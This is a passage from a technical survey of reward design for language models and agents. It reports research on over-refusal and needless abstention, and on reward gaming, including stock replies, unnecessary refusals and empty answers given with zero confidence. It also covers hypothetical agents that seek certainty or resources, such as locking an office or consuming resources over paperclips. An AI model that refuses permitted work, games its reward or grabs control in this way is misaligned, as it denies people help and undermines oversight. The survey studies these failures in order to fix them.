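A training step on harmful examples increases m if its direction aligns more with the adjustment that would make the model refuse x than with the one that would make it help. Chen and colleagues found that it typically does. Correct examples of look-alikes decrease m, but the combined effect of the harmful examples can be larger.

Their remedy removes the part of each look-alike's adjustment that lies along the directions most common among harmful requests. They also train the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They report improvements over the second-best method of up to 14% on over-refusal and 1.2% on safety. But the remedy fits their diagnosis less closely than it first appears, because it leaves the harmful examples' adjustments unchanged, and these still pull on the look-alikes.

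### A reward that favored refusing

A reward can also favor refusal directly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built one deliberately to see what models that handle images and text would do with it:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

For an ambiguous request, refusing always earns 1.5 more than answering. Refusing can also earn more when every request is either definitely risky or definitely harmless but the model can't tell which. If the chance that a request is risky is p, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing earns more whenever p is above one in three.

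A second version of the reward gave −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, plus credit for using words from a reference answer. A larger model then judged how often the trained models exploited the reward, for example by refusing unnecessarily or giving a stock reply. The rate fell from 42.6% with the first reward to 25.5% with the second for the smallest model (2 billion parameters), and from 18.3% to 11.9% for the largest (32 billion).

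These figures come from training and testing without any ambiguous requests, so the improvement must have come from changes other than the new payoff for such requests, most likely the credit for matching a reference answer. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests, the smallest model's rate rose by 5.5 points with the first reward and by 5.1 with the second, which favored answering them. Because the increases are so similar, the experiment provides less evidence about that payoff than its design might suggest.

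### Teaching the difference

In the toy model, one harmless example was enough to bring the Python question's score back to 0, because it shared the right feature with the harmful example. Xue and colleagues tried this by replacing about 22,000 general harmless requests with 248 made from the harmful training data. One model's refusals fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems, and from nearly 100% to 59% on difficult OR-Bench prompts. But the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8% on one test and from 0 to 3% on another.

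The method looks good in this comparison partly because the alternative did so badly, refusing 96% of mathematics problems. Before any of this training, the same model refused only 17% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, but it also carried out most harmful requests.

Lu and colleagues instead separate the two kinds of prompt before ordinary safety training begins. They take 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, and adjust roughly the first half of the network's layers so that its internal representations of the two groups move apart. The next table compares this method with safety training alone and with safety training that includes the look-alikes as examples to answer.

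| Model | Training | OR-Bench harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 34% | 95% |
| | With look-alikes as examples | 53% | 95% |
| | With separation first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 59% | 93% |
| | With look-alikes as examples | 59% | 91% |
| | With separation first | 85% | 91% |

The models answered many more harmless prompts and lost very little safety, which is good evidence that the gap between the two kinds of request widened. Llama-3-8B did lose some general ability. Its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version only 46% of the time.

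### Reasoning about the request

Some developers train models on written reasoning about whether a request is harmful (called rationales), or use RL to teach them to reason before they answer. A model that reasons about what "kill" means in a question about software should have less need to rely on the word itself.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, accept that such training reduces some unnecessary refusals, but suspect that the reasoning often merely approves a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models rarely considered how they might carry out a request, and when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful too. Because all of the prompts were clearly harmful, the test gives only indirect evidence about how the models reason when a request is ambiguous.

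Kim and Kumar reward the reasoning and the answer for opposite things. On harmful prompts, the model earns more for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning, up to a cap, and more for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns a reward for being helpful. Kim and Kumar hope that working through dangerous readings of requests will make the model better at recognizing when a request has none.

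They first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. They then stopped training on responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, but this made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. They finally succeeded by applying each reward only to its own part of the response.

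Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer. A version rewarded only for the answer scored 0.892, and an earlier model nearly five times the size scored 0.909.

The combined measure is an odd choice because it is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, which scores uneven rates higher than even ones with the same average. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that gets 70% right on both. This matters less at a score of 0.930, because neither rate can be below 85%. A practical drawback of the method is that the model deliberately writes out harmful reasoning, so a developer would need to be careful about who can read it.

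### Checking the response before sending it

Chang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and check its responses. Their system uses the prompt to estimate the probability that the model should refuse. If the estimate is high and the model has answered, the system substitutes a standard refusal. If the estimate is low and the model has refused, the system prompts it again with extra guidance. Otherwise, the system leaves the response unchanged.

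| Model | Harmful refused (HarmBench) | Harmless refused (OR-Bench) | Harmless refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% → 90% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% → 98% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% → 95% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

The system is much better at adding refusals than at removing them. Chang and colleagues point out that replacing an answer with a standard refusal always works, but a model that tries again after a wrong refusal may refuse again. If the check catches 90% of both kinds of mistake and half of the second attempts succeed, the system corrects 90% of the answers that should have been refusals but only 45% of the wrong refusals.

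This explains why over-refusal fell so little, but not why it rose in four of the six cases. It can only have risen because the check misclassified harmless prompts as harmful and replaced good answers with refusals.

For more ordinary requests, the check did little harm. It changed none of the models' answers to 1,319 mathematics problems, and between 2 and 47 of their answers to 3,153 science and technology questions. But at the highest of those rates, about 1.5%, the check would add about 15 wrong refusals in the earlier example, where only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful.

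### Partial help

Under all these fixes, a model either complies or refuses, but it can also answer part of a request. For example, it might explain how a disease spreads without giving laboratory instructions.

Suppose a full answer is worth 1 to an honest user and does 30 units of harm if the user is an attacker. A partial answer is worth 0.6 to the honest user but does only 1.5 units of harm. Refusing is worth 0 either way. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse whenever the chance of an attacker is above 3.2%. With the partial answer available, the best choices are:

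| Chance that the user is an attacker | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | Full answer |
| 1.4% to 29% | Partial answer |
| Above 29% | Refusal |

Most people the model would have refused now get something useful. Those between 1.4% and 3.2% get less than before. The partial answer helps only because it removes much more of the harm than of the benefit. If it cut both in half, it would always be worth half as much as the full answer, and the best choice would again be either a full answer or a refusal.

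OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that the company used for GPT-5. The method assesses whether the model's output is safe instead of classifying the user's intent, and it rewards the most helpful response that OpenAI's safety policy allows. OpenAI reports that the model became more helpful, that it became safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, and that its remaining failures were less serious.

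Partial help is harder to evaluate than refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models in their study often gave hedged, incomplete help with the most dangerous protein targets, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Such a response could be a good compromise, but it could also withhold the one thing a scientist needs, or give too much help, particularly if an attacker can combine several partial answers. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges disagreed about these same kinds of response.

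### When over-refusal is worth the cost

If a harmful answer could contribute to a disaster, many unnecessary refusals may be justified. In the example with 1,000 requests, refusing prevents 9.5 harmful answers and turns away 49.5 harmless requests. Refusing is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal.

Harmful requests involving the worst dangers are probably much rarer than that. If 10 in a million requests are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the model wrongly refuses about 50,000 requests to prevent 9.5 harmful answers. A harmful answer then has to be more than 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the refusals. Help with a biological weapon could easily be that bad, because it could lead to a pandemic that nobody can undo, while someone wrongly refused an answer about a virus can usually look elsewhere.

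But that last point also weakens the argument, because attackers can look elsewhere too. If nine out of ten attackers would get the same help from another model, refusing prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the required ratio rises to more than 50,000. Campbell and colleagues make a similar complaint about cybersecurity, where attackers can choose tools that never refuse, while defenders often have to use the models their employers approve. A defender who is wrongly refused help during an attack may lose the system.

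The case for accepting over-refusal is therefore strongest for the few requests where the possible harm is extreme and help is hard to find elsewhere. It doesn't support the same threshold for every question that mentions a pathogen or an exploit. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes finer distinctions, rating each request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is.

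These ratings depend on what the user wants the model to do, not on who the user claims to be. In one of the framework's examples, three leading models refused a request, then complied with the same request when it had a different introduction. An attacker can rewrite an introduction in seconds, so a model that relies on it will keep refusing too much and complying too much.

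## Answering or saying "I don't know"

A language model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model trained to maximize its score should always guess. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues with arguing that this scoring is one reason models hallucinate, or state false things with confidence.

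Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering is worth

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. A designer who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is how Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) present the rule in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

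For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones. Its expected total scores are:

| Scoring | Answer everything | Answer only the easy half | Answer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| λ = 3 | −80 | 30 | 0 |

Selective answering is the best policy under both penalties. But at λ = 3, a model that starts out answering everything can also improve its score a great deal by answering nothing.

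### Always guessing, or hardly answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on factual questions. They compared binary (right-or-wrong) rewards with fixed three-level rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the λ = 1 rule. The table also includes their own method, also called KARL. All figures are percentages of test questions.

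| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| | Binary | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 |
| | Three-level | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| | Binary | 37.0 | 0 | 63.0 |
| | Three-level | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Binary rewards eliminated abstention. Three-level rewards made both models much more cautious. In one run with a small batch size, the model quickly began abstaining on every question. The other three-level runs didn't go that far, but Qwen still answered only 17% of questions.

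The cause lies in how the training algorithm, GRPO, turns rewards into learning signals. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the three-level reward, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so the model learns to abstain. Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affected abstention, the most common were those with wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. A model can therefore learn to abstain before it learns to retrieve answers it could have given.

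If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly. The same problem can occur at the other extreme. When Gao and colleagues began with binary rewards alone, the model completely stopped abstaining. A later stage that rewarded abstention couldn't restore the behavior because the model never abstained and so never received the reward.

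KARL sets rewards according to the group of responses to a question. If any response is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training uses binary rewards for half of the questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns when to abstain. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

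This avoided the early collapse, but it also changed the threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering is better on average when

q > (1 − q)⁷

or when q is above about 20%. A larger group would lower the threshold further. KARL's models answered more questions than the three-level ones but also made more mistakes, and a reward that favors riskier guesses may explain part of both differences.

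### A correct reward that trains silence

Che and colleagues show mathematically how a model can stop answering even when the reward favors selective answers. Their model of the choice begins with a single number, v, for each question. The language model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections, and otherwise abstains. Let m be the expected score for answering, (1 + λ)q − λ, and let v₀ be the base model's value of v. With a KL penalty of strength β, training pushes v in proportion to

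σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull back toward the base model. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. When the model rarely answers, it gets little evidence about the reward for answering, and the KL penalty's pull weakens by the same factor.

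This factor doesn't cause a collapse by itself. If every question had its own v, the push would always have the right sign and training would eventually find nearly the right policy. But a network shares many parameters across questions. In the example with λ = 3, m is 0.6 for easy questions and −2.2 for hard ones, or −0.8 on average. Lowering a parameter that affects all questions avoids the large losses on hard questions but also makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

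The model could recover by learning to treat the two kinds of question differently. But the adjustments that would teach it to do this are scaled by the same shrinking factor, so it learns the distinction more and more slowly as it answers less often.

The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite and small even when the model always abstains. If the base model answers 88% of the time, the penalty for total abstention is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 at β = 0.01. Answering at the base model's rate loses an average of 0.70 per question, so total abstention still increases the penalized score. In the simplest case, where all questions share one v, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty on v cancel out at v = −78, where the model answers about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help because the penalty would then become infinite as the answer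 rate approaches zero.

To find the speed of the collapse, let p be the small probability of answering. The factor in front is then about p, so v falls at a rate of about 0.8p. Since p is roughly eᵛ, p falls at a rate of about 0.8p², which gives

p ≈ 1/(0.8t)

after training time t. The average reward is −0.8p, or about −1/t. It rises toward zero, so the reward curve shows steady improvement while the model goes silent. Che and colleagues prove a similar 1/t law, up to logarithmic factors, for a model that can distinguish questions to some extent. The law holds for a limited period, because the model can eventually learn to answer the profitable questions again. But recovery can take far longer than any realistic training run.

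The proof has three central conditions:

- answering everything must lose on average, so the average chance of being right must be below λ/(1 + λ);
- the questions must share a signal with a limited range, so that changes for one question affect the others;
- abstention must be a separate action that the model either takes or doesn't take.

Within the class of models they analyze, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

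Another problem is that GRPO cancels the effect of the penalty λ when answers are rare, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight responses is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7 whether λ is 1, 3 or 9. A lone correct answer gets +√7. The algorithm therefore behaves as if λ were 1 and encourages answers with more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the designer chose λ = 3 to set the threshold at 75%. Some training systems discard groups whose responses all earn the same reward and sample more, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected push per sampled response. It only uses more samples for each training step.

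### Testing the collapse

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose on average. Each response had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing. They then measured the model's probability of answering on 500 separate questions it was good at.

The median probability that the model would answer an easy question fell from essentially 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a matched control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty. The median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

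In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still withheld many answers it could have given. The recovery fits the theory, although one run can't show how long recovery usually takes.

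The experimental results may not hold in ordinary conversations. Both models came from one family, the researchers built the training mixtures to meet the first condition, and neither model could abstain in its own words. The proof for longer responses also assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters. Real language models don't separate them, but the experiments show that a collapse can happen in a fully shared network.

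Other researchers have reported success with three-level rewards, including Wei and colleagues with their 2025 method, TruthRL. Che and colleagues give three reasons why their result doesn't contradict these reports. The successful systems used λ = 1, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty made no difference. Those systems' training data may also have been easy enough that answering every question didn't lose reward on average. Finally, a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse, because reward also rises during one.

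The last reason is a good warning about relying on reward curves, but it can't explain away a model that still answers well on a test. The second can be checked against data from the KARL experiments, where the untrained Llama model was right on about 41% of the questions it attempted, and Qwen on about 34%. If the training questions were similarly hard, answering everything would have lost reward on average even at λ = 1. Three-level rewards did make both models overcautious, but in most of those runs the models didn't abstain on every question, so a developer can't predict from this condition alone how far a particular run will go.

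### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-level reward but adjust how strongly training encourages abstention. For each group, they calculate p̂, the share of attempted answers that were correct, and add

s(1 − 2p̂)

to the advantage of every abstention, where s sets the strength and is normally 1. If one of six attempts is correct, each abstention gains 0.67. If five of six are correct, each loses 0.67.

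Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward for abstention instead. On hard questions, this raised the group's average reward and so reduced the advantage of the few correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the fixed three-level reward. Adjusting the advantages afterward does not change the signal for correct answers.

The gains from TIAR were modest. Pan and colleagues scored abstention with F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% and 72.7%. These figures come from single training runs of 20 steps. A strength of s = 0.3 did much worse than 0 or 1, which suggests that the results vary considerably.

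TIAR doesn't solve the two problems that KARL exposed. When every attempt in a group is wrong, TIAR pushes the model even harder toward abstention, although Gao and colleagues blame these groups for early overcaution. When every response is an abstention, p̂ is undefined, so TIAR can't make any adjustment. It may improve a model that still answers fairly often, but it can't get a model that always abstains to start answering again.

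### Rewarding honest confidence

A different approach removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the developer later sets the minimum confidence for showing an answer to users.

This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. As a reward, the score is

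−(c − y)²

If the chance of being right is 70%, stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.30 and stating 50% earns −0.25.

But a model can also earn a good Brier score by being certain that it is wrong. If q is its chance of being right and it reports that confidence honestly, its expected score is −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 when q is 50% and 0 when q is 0. A model that gives an empty answer with zero confidence therefore scores higher than one that makes a real attempt at a hard question.

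In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded only the calibration of its stated confidence. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy was also 0.

Their own method, RLCR, adds a reward for correctness:

y − (c − y)²

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is now q², which rises as the model becomes more likely to be right. The best policy provably gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is.

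On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On six other test sets, the error was 0.21 rather than 0.46, so its stated confidence was more useful but could still be far off on unfamiliar questions.

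The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a lot. Tan and colleagues compared several combinations using a model with 3 billion parameters. The table's second column gives a threshold for the chance of being right. Below that threshold, giving up with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, with much larger penalties for confident mistakes. The last three columns give accuracy on mathematics problems from DeepMath and on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

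| Reward | Giving up pays below | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 65% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | never | 51% | 63% | 20% |

Doubling the Brier part reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. As the theory predicts, the model gave up more often on questions it was less likely to get right. The same reward did almost no harm on an easier set of mathematics problems, where the model was right 95% of the time.

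A flawed reward doesn't always cause this failure. Damani and colleagues also tried correctness plus the logarithmic score. The model gave up on nearly every round of a toy guessing game, but it kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA experiment used a larger model and a different training setup than Tan and colleagues used with the same reward, which may explain its better result.

Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1, while RLCR uses exactly 1. With a weight of α, the expected reward for honest confidence is (α − 1)q + q², where q is the probability of a correct answer. At α = 1, the best policy is still correct, but the reward is flat at q = 0, so a model that is certain to fail gains almost no reward from a slight improvement. A larger weight rewards even that first improvement, so training can reach the same best policy more easily.

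Confidence training also avoids the factor that shrinks when a model stops answering, because every response includes an answer and a confidence. Che and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, with a correctness weight of 2. The share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the network's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could learn to state it in words.

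With a good confidence estimate, a developer can require 50% confidence for trivia answers and 90% for medical ones without retraining the model. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a threshold while the model is still writing. A small separate network estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the system stops if the estimate falls too low. On difficult mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the system stopped it on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for earlier methods. Stopping this often also cut the number of correct answers from 16 to about 6 per 100 problems.

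### Scores that hide silence

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model that gave empty answers had a calibration error of zero, the best possible score. It stated no confidence and was never right, so its confidence matched its accuracy. A developer who checked only its calibration error and Brier score would not have noticed that it had become useless.

Other summary scores have different blind spots. Gao and colleagues judge their models by a reliability score, where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

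(1 − U)(1 − F) + U · T

A model scores 0 if it always abstains or is always wrong. By this measure, Qwen did worse with three-level training than without it, scoring 26.0 against 44.9 out of 100, although its share of wrong answers had fallen from 44.5% to 5.1%. Under the λ = 1 rule, the trained model would do better, with 6.8 points per 100 questions against −21.5 for the untrained one. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so reporting the shares of correct, wrong and skipped questions is more informative than either score. Forcing the model to answer the questions it skipped would also show how many it could have got right.

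A designer therefore has to get the reward, the training and the test right separately. The reward must be highest for the intended behavior, which isn't the case when only calibration is rewarded. Training must be able to reach that behavior, but it may fail to with a three-level reward, even if the threshold is right. The test must detect both kinds of failure, and calibration error can't do this when a model has stopped trying to answer.

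## Setting a target instead of a maximum

Most of the rewards described so far increase as an agent gets more of something, such as progress, wins or correct answers. A designer can instead reward the agent for having enough of it.

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. A satisficer stops looking for a better result once it reaches its aspiration level, the lowest result it will accept. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule of this kind. The rule multiplies the share of past tries that went to an action by how far the action's average reward is above or below the aspiration level.

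Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.4 and another gives 0.6. The agent tries the worse one first, then always takes the action that scores highest under the rule. With an aspiration level of 0.3, the worse action is good enough, so the agent never leaves it. With a level of 0.5, the agent moves to the better action and stays there. With a level of 0.7, both actions fall short, and an action's score drops the more often the agent tries it. The agent therefore never stops switching, and takes the better action three-quarters of the time. The paper likewise finds that exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high.

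An aspiration level is only a minimum, so a satisficer that needs four crates may be equally content with 4,000. A set-point reward penalizes excess as well:

−(x − x*)²

Here x is the quantity the designer cares about and x* is its target. The curve is the same as the squared penalty on a robot's movements, but it peaks at x* instead of at zero. (A target win rate for a game opponent is another objective of this kind.)

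Animals keep many quantities, such as body temperature, within narrow ranges, which is called homeostasis. A homeostatic reward adds up one term for each need, and each term is highest when that need is at its set point. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) points out that excess then harms the need the agent was serving, not just its other needs.

Suppose an agent has up to 10 hours to gather food and water, and an hour spent on food is worth 1.1 times as much as one spent on water. The table compares a plain sum, a sum with diminishing returns (the square root of the hours) and a set-point reward with a target of 4 hours for each need.

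| Hours on food | Hours on water | Plain sum | Diminishing returns | Set points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 3.48 | −52 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 4.70 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 4.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | −52 |

With the plain sum, the agent scores highest by gathering no water. With diminishing returns, the best split is about 5.5 hours of food and 4.5 of water, but the agent would still use every hour available, even a thousand. Only the set-point agent stops before its time runs out. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest homeostasis for needs with a natural upper limit, and diminishing returns for things where more is always useful as a means to something else.

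### An agent can always be more certain

The main objection to targets is that a limited goal doesn't limit what an agent will do to reach it. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the task of filling a cauldron. Suppose an agent earns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After filling it, the agent is 99% sure that it is full, and each round of checking and topping up cuts the remaining doubt by 90%. The first round adds 0.009 to the expected reward, the second adds 0.0009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so an agent with nothing else to gain will never stop checking.

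The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about a superintelligent machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine could never rule out that it had imagined some of them, so it would keep acquiring resources to become more certain. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, asks how anyone could request ten paperclips without the machine using the universe to slightly improve its odds of success.

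With a set-point reward, the problem arises even if the agent can measure everything perfectly. The expected reward is

−(average of x − x*)² − variance of x

so the agent gains by making x more predictable. Suppose an agent controls the temperature of an office and has a target of 21 degrees. The average is exactly 21, but people come and go, so the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. That variation costs the agent 0.25. If locking the doors would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the cost would fall to 0.01. The agent therefore gains 0.24 by locking everyone in. The temperature is moderate, but the agent's behavior is not.

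A character in a fighting game can't lock any doors, however exact its target. But this objection becomes more serious as agents gain more ways to affect their surroundings and get better at finding them.

One option is to give the agent a target range instead of an exact target. Suppose the office agent has no penalty while the temperature is within 1 degree of the target, and the squared penalty applies only to the excess. If the temperature follows a bell curve, leaving the doors unlocked now raises the expected penalty by only about 0.003. A small penalty for effort can outweigh that. If the effort penalty for locking the doors is 0.01, this agent will leave them unlocked, while the agent with the exact target will still lock them. In the cauldron example, an effort penalty of 0.0005 per round of checking would make the agent stop after two rounds.

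A designer can also set a fixed budget. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats budgets and decisions about when to stop as a basic part of how agents work, since an agent always has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to devote to a choice.

But a penalty for effort is another proxy. Locking every door in a building might take a single command, less effort than adjusting the heating all day. A satisficer could also hand the job to something without its limits. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice, so a satisficer might build a maximizer.

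### Passing down a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that never tries to maximize anything. Its goal is an aspiration set, a range of acceptable expected totals for one or more measures. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each, and it doesn't treat a lower price as better.

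Before each step, the agent works out which totals would still be achievable after each action. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, so that the expected total stays within the aspiration set. After acting, it observes the result and adopts a new aspiration set for the rest of the task. Each new set is achievable, so the method guarantees that the expected total for the whole task is in the original range.

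For example, suppose a robot should deliver four to six crates per shift. With a cart it can deliver up to three, and with a truck it has to deliver between seven and twelve. The method moves the four-to-six range just far enough to fit each option, which gives one to three crates for the cart and seven to nine for the truck. It then mixes the two equally:

½ × (1 to 3) + ½ × (7 to 9) = 4 to 6

The robot meets its goal on average but misses it on every shift. To reduce this risk, Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions whose ranges are close to the original range, or whose results vary little.

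Because the goal concerns only the average, the agent has no reason to seek certainty. Locking the office doors doesn't change the average temperature, so the agent gains nothing by doing it. But a strong preference for low variance would restore the incentive to seek certainty, so a designer can't remove the coin flip just by telling the agent to minimize variance.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such measure outright. They propose combining several into one score and having the agent choose actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. One of their measures is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Another is how far its behavior departs from a default policy, such as one learned by observing people.

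The method needs a complete model of the environment, and the agent must never be able to return to an earlier state. It also has to calculate extreme policies to find out what is achievable. With a single measure, these are the policies that give the largest and smallest totals, and the agent uses them as reference points. Preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that RL could learn these policies where no complete model exists.

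*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its system maximizes one main objective when choosing a response and requires the other objectives only to reach a threshold. The main objective still has no upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether the method reduces reward overoptimization.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting how far an agent can depart from behavior the designer trusts. Her quantilizer starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it could draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, rank them, and choose one of the best 100 at random.

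This gives a limit on harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top actions have a combined probability of q under γ, and the quantilizer scales them up so that they add up to 1. No action's probability can therefore grow by more than a factor of 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

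Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If that harm is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.1, or 0.01.

The worst case can happen if, for example, one trusted action in 1,000 causes an accident and that action also has the highest estimated utility.

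| q | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% |
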